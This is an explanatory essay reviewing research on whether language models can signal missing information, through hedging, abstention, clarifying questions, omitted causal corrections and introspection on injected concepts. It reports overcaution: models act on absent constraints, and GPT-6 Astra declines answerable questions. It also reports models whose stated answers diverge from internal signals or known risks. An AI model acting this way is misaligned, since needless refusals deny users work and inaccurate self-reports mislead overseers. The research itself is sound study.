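People often write "I may be missing something", so a language model can learn to write it whether or not anything is missing. The sentence is a meaningful report only if the model writes it more often, or words it more strongly, when something is missing.

Suppose the farmer thinks there is a 20% chance that a plan leaves out something important. If the model warns about 60% of incomplete plans and 10% of complete ones, a warning multiplies the odds of an omission by six, from 1:4 to 6:4, which raises the probability to 60%. If it warns about 90% of both, the probability stays at 20%, because a warning is equally likely whether or not the plan is complete.

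Like pair prediction, this test depends on a comparison. Someone has to construct matched tasks with and without an omission, so they must already know what the omission is. Any estimate of how well the model would do on omissions that nobody has thought of is an extrapolation.

A language model can express more doubt about familiar topics than about unfamiliar ones. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) describes a model trained only on Classical Chinese that did this. Its internal activity distinguished real from invented history, but its hedging followed the conventions of the books in its training data.

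Li and colleagues apply the same comparison to choices. Their 100 scenarios come in pairs that differ by a small edit, such as changing "couch" to "lamp". The edit removes an unstated constraint and reverses the choice people prefer. The table gives results for four of the ten models they tested.

| | Chose the cautious option when the constraint applied | Chose it when the constraint did not apply | Difference, in points |
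|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 12% | 84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 18% | 82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92% | 31% | 61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80% | 39% | 41 |
| Human raters | 96.5% | 9.8% | 86.7 |

Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the cases where the constraint applies, but it also acted on constraints that were not there, as all ten models did. The human figure is somewhat inflated, because the raters' agreement also determined which scenarios were included.

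Telling a model to look for what it has missed did not help much. Li and colleagues told four models to think step by step, to list the necessary preconditions, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the twelve combinations of model and instruction reliably improved the difference, by 4 points. Another instruction, to imagine that the most salient resource was unavailable, made DeepSeek R1 choose the cautious option 31 points more often when no constraint applied, and hardly changed its choices when one did. A farmer who adds "consider what you might be missing" to every request could likewise get more warnings that are less informative.

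### Recognising a risk and acting on it

Several studies compare what models say about risks when asked with what they do while working, though not all include harmless cases for comparison. In *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge*, Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested models as agents that use software tools, for example to free up space on a full disk. When asked about a short description of a risky action, the models called it risky more than 98% of the time. They identified 60% to 88% of the same risks in detailed records of an agent's actions. When they had to continue the task themselves, they acted safely in only 5% to 26% of cases.

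The 98% is weak evidence of knowledge, because every action described was risky and a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The low rates of safe action may also exaggerate the problem, since the cases came from runs in which agents had already done something dangerous. A general safety reminder raised GPT-4o's rate of safe action from 9% to 54%, which suggests that many of its failures were due to inattention.

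*SafetyALFRED* (Torres-Fonseca, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller gap in simulated kitchens. Given a written description of the scene, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 92.5% of hazards when asked but corrected only 60.1% while doing a household task. For fall hazards, the figures were 76.5% and 11.8%. The study used older models and tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on only 100 examples.

### Declining to answer and asking for information

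A model can also report a gap by declining to answer. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that have no definite answer. In one, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without being told the dog's weight. They also made mathematics problems unanswerable by deleting facts needed to solve them. They counted a response as an abstention if the model declined to answer, asked for details or expressed uncertainty.

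The 20 models, mostly from 2024, abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions to which nobody knows the answer, but hardly ever on a set of medical questions. Larger models did no better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average, and models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their written reasoning. The reduction may depend on what the training rewards. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) uses answerable and unanswerable questions of similar difficulty, and reports that rewarding efficient reasoning improved abstention.

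Some current models report insufficient evidence even when a question can be answered. *EarthRecord* (2026) tests models on questions about four decades of satellite images and lets them answer "insufficient evidence". Ten models, including GPT-6 Astra, each chose this in at least 30 of the 36 runs where it was correct. But GPT-6 Astra also chose it in 39% of runs on answerable questions that involve recognising something in an image, mostly without having looked at an image. It declined 25 of these questions in every run, and Claude Opus 5.5 answered 12 of those 25 correctly in every run. GPT-6 Astra's abstentions are still informative, because they are at least 44 percentage points more frequent where the evidence is insufficient, but many of them occur because it stopped searching too early.

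*FinCutBench* (2026) shows a similar pattern with financial questions about January to September 2026. When GPT-6 Astra could answer "I don't know", it did so 96.4% of the time, and 98.4% of its other answers were right. When it had to choose one of four answers to the same questions, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the rate of guessing. It had therefore said "I don't know" to many questions on which it had useful information.

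A better way to distinguish excessive caution from overconfidence is to change only whether a right answer is available. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) does this by replacing the correct option in a multiple-choice question with a wrong one. A model is too cautious if it abstains on both versions and too confident if it chooses an answer on both.

Offering "insufficient evidence" as an answer reminds a model that evidence may be insufficient. Without that reminder, older models rarely raised the issue. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models questions such as "Who was the president?", which does not specify a year. Most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked whether each question was ambiguous. When they were just asked the question, even the models most inclined to seek clarification did so in only about 5% of answers. These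 figures probably overstate the gap between recognising ambiguity and reporting it, because the models also called many clear questions ambiguous.

Agents that work on long tasks ask questions somewhat more often. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on simulated office tasks with some necessary information removed, and could ask a user questions. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On incompletely specified software-repair tasks in *LHAW* (2026), the ability to ask raised GPT-5.2's success rate by 22 percentage points, to 91%, but did not raise Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

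### Finding what an analysis omits

The sprayer's omission is harder to detect than a dog's missing weight, because the plan can be carried out without the missing fact. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) studied this kind of omission by asking current models to write programs that predict, for example, which children reported to a welfare hotline are at high risk. The useful prediction is what would happen to a child if nobody intervened. But the records include children whom an investigation helped, so a program trained on all the outcomes will rate similar children as safer than they would be without help.

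One remedy is to learn only from cases without intervention. This works if the recorded facts explain why some families got help and others did not, and if there are enough comparable cases without help. Zhang and Coston set similar tasks in healthcare and job training. The table shows results for five models available in September 2026, including GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, with 150 responses per task.

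| | Child welfare | Healthcare | Job training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation mentions the problem, without a hint | 80% | 42% | 81% |
| Program corrects for it, without a hint | 23% | 2% | 78% |
| Program corrects for it, after a plain description of the setting | 100% | 99% | 99% |

The description covered how the intervention affects outcomes and when people would use the predictions, but did not include the remedy. These models evidently had the concepts they needed but often failed to use them. Six older models given the same description corrected the problem only 51% to 57% of the time, so a reminder is not always enough.

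In 57% of the child-welfare responses without a hint, the explanation mentioned the problem but the program did not correct it. Most of those responses also stated that the program did not estimate the risk without intervention. That statement is a true and specific report of an omission, but an agency that ran the program without reading the explanation would still rank the children wrongly.

Claude Fable 5.1 corrected the problem in all 30 job-training responses but in only 7 of 30 on child welfare. Zhang and Coston suspect that the models did best on job training because those data are famous in research on cause and effect. Every task in the study contained the same flaw, so the study doesn't show whether the models would also mention it where past decisions had made no difference.

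*Context-Aware Reasoning On Parametric Knowledge for Inferring Causal Variables* (2024) removes variables from cause-and-effect diagrams and asks models to supply them, with or without a list of options. It reports promising results, especially when the missing variable is a step between a known cause and a known effect. If the farmer asked what might connect spray A to poor yields in the neighbouring orchard, a model could well suggest the death of pollinating bees. But she would already have noticed the poor yields and told the model that something was missing.

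Unintended effects may be the hardest to elicit from a model. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) finds that models judging the effects of policies fail systematically when the result is counter-intuitive. The cobra bounty had a counter-intuitive result, but a model could name it simply because the story is well known.

Asking a model which facts it used does not establish whether it used them. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models mathematics problems that included irrelevant facts and asked them to list the facts they had used. Most of the 18 models scored well below people on metacognition, the group of tasks that includes this one. However, the scoring compares each list with the facts that a solution requires, so a model could score well by working out which facts it should have used.

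### Comparing reports with internal states

Researchers can sometimes find a sign of missing knowledge inside a model. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find directions in a model's activity that indicate whether it recognises a named athlete or film. These directions also affected whether the model declined to answer.

Later work finds that models often leave such signals out of their answers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally distinguish unsolvable problems from solvable ones, but their answers do not indicate this. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) studies models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Their confidence in an answer indicated whether it was right, but not whether the question was answerable. A readout of the models' internal activity recovered much of the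 distinction between answerable and unanswerable questions. An engineer might therefore get a better warning that a question is unanswerable by reading a model's internal activity than by asking the model.

All these signals respond to something in the question, such as an unfamiliar name or an impossible condition. If the farmer asks for a spraying plan without mentioning bees, the request contains no unfamiliar word to trigger a signal.

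Introspection experiments test whether a model can report an internal state that the experimenter controls. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added a pattern representing a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a model's activity in some trials but not others, and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected about 20% of the injections and gave almost no false alarms. This difference between trials with and without an injection makes the reports meaningful, even though the models missed most injections.

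It is less clear what the reports are about. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the wording of the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four models with public parameters often reported an injection in these trials too, even after instructions to distinguish an injection from the effect of the prompt. Singh and colleagues conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, not that someone has altered their activity. They also re-examined experiments in which models predicted labels derived from their own internal activity, and found that simple classifiers predicted the labels as well using only the input.

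A report that something is unusual could still serve as a local warning, though two other replications suggest that the warning would be limited. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026), models detected an injection before they could identify the concept, and their wrong guesses came before their right ones. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), the probabilities that a model computed for its next words contained evidence of the injection, but the model usually denied it when answering. Training helps models detect and name injected concepts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites work in which fine-tuned models detected up to 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of concepts that were not in their training.

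These experiments test whether a model can detect a concept added to its activity, but an omission doesn't add anything. When a model writes a spraying plan that leaves out bees, its activity may show nothing unusual, since many of the plans it learned from probably left them out too. Success at detecting injected concepts is therefore only indirect evidence that a model could detect a concept it failed to use.

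### Concepts absent from the training text

The case for optimism is that few consequences of ordinary plans are new to everyone. Somebody has probably written about most of the ways a spray could cause harm, so the difficulty is usually getting the model to use what it has learned. Results with current models support this, since a plain description of the setting was enough to correct nearly all the prediction programs.

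Models trained only on old text show what happens when the training text lacks a concept. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) trained a model on 12,262 Chinese books selected as written before 1840. When prompted with "The fire-wheel carriage is", which uses a mid-nineteenth-century term for a train, the model continued "so named because it has the force of fire". Nothing in the continuation indicated that the term was new to the model.

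The model's predictions did contain a sign of the gap. Relative to a modern model, accounts of events after 1840 were about 38% harder for it to predict than accounts of events up to 1820. Modern models compared with one another showed almost no such difference. But Liu needed a second model to measure this, and the sign appears only when someone supplies text about the later events. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) likewise reports that, for models whose training text ends between 1875 and 1930, text from after the cutoff is 19% to 42% harder to predict. A model from 1913 asked to list the risks of an insecticide is given no later text, so this sign cannot appear.

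A model can, however, describe some new things by combining old concepts. The phrase "a powder that makes birds lay eggs with thin shells" uses only words known in 1913, but it describes a harm of the insecticide DDT that scientists discovered decades later. A model is unable to describe a concept missing from the text only if it cannot build that concept from others, and it is hard to tell in advance which concepts those are.

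In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) trained small models on sums such as 3+4−2=5, leaving out every problem in which zero was one of the numbers or the answer. The digit 0 still appeared in answers such as 10. The models could not solve problems with zero, although they did well when other digits were left out in the same way. Training on tens or hundreds of examples with zero improved their results substantially, and earlier training on ordinary English roughly halved the number of examples they needed. The English text still contained number words, presumably including "zero". The largest of the main models had 124 million parameters, so the results don't establish that current models would fail.

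Experimenters cannot run such tests by telling a current model to ignore what people learned after 1930, because this does not reliably remove the later knowledge (*Time Machine Experiments*, 2026). The paper describes an alternative, Talkie, a conversational model with 13 billion parameters trained on English text published before 1930. An experimenter could ask Talkie for plans whose harms became known only after 1930, and for similar plans whose harms people already understood, then check whether "I may be missing something" appears more often in the first set of answers.
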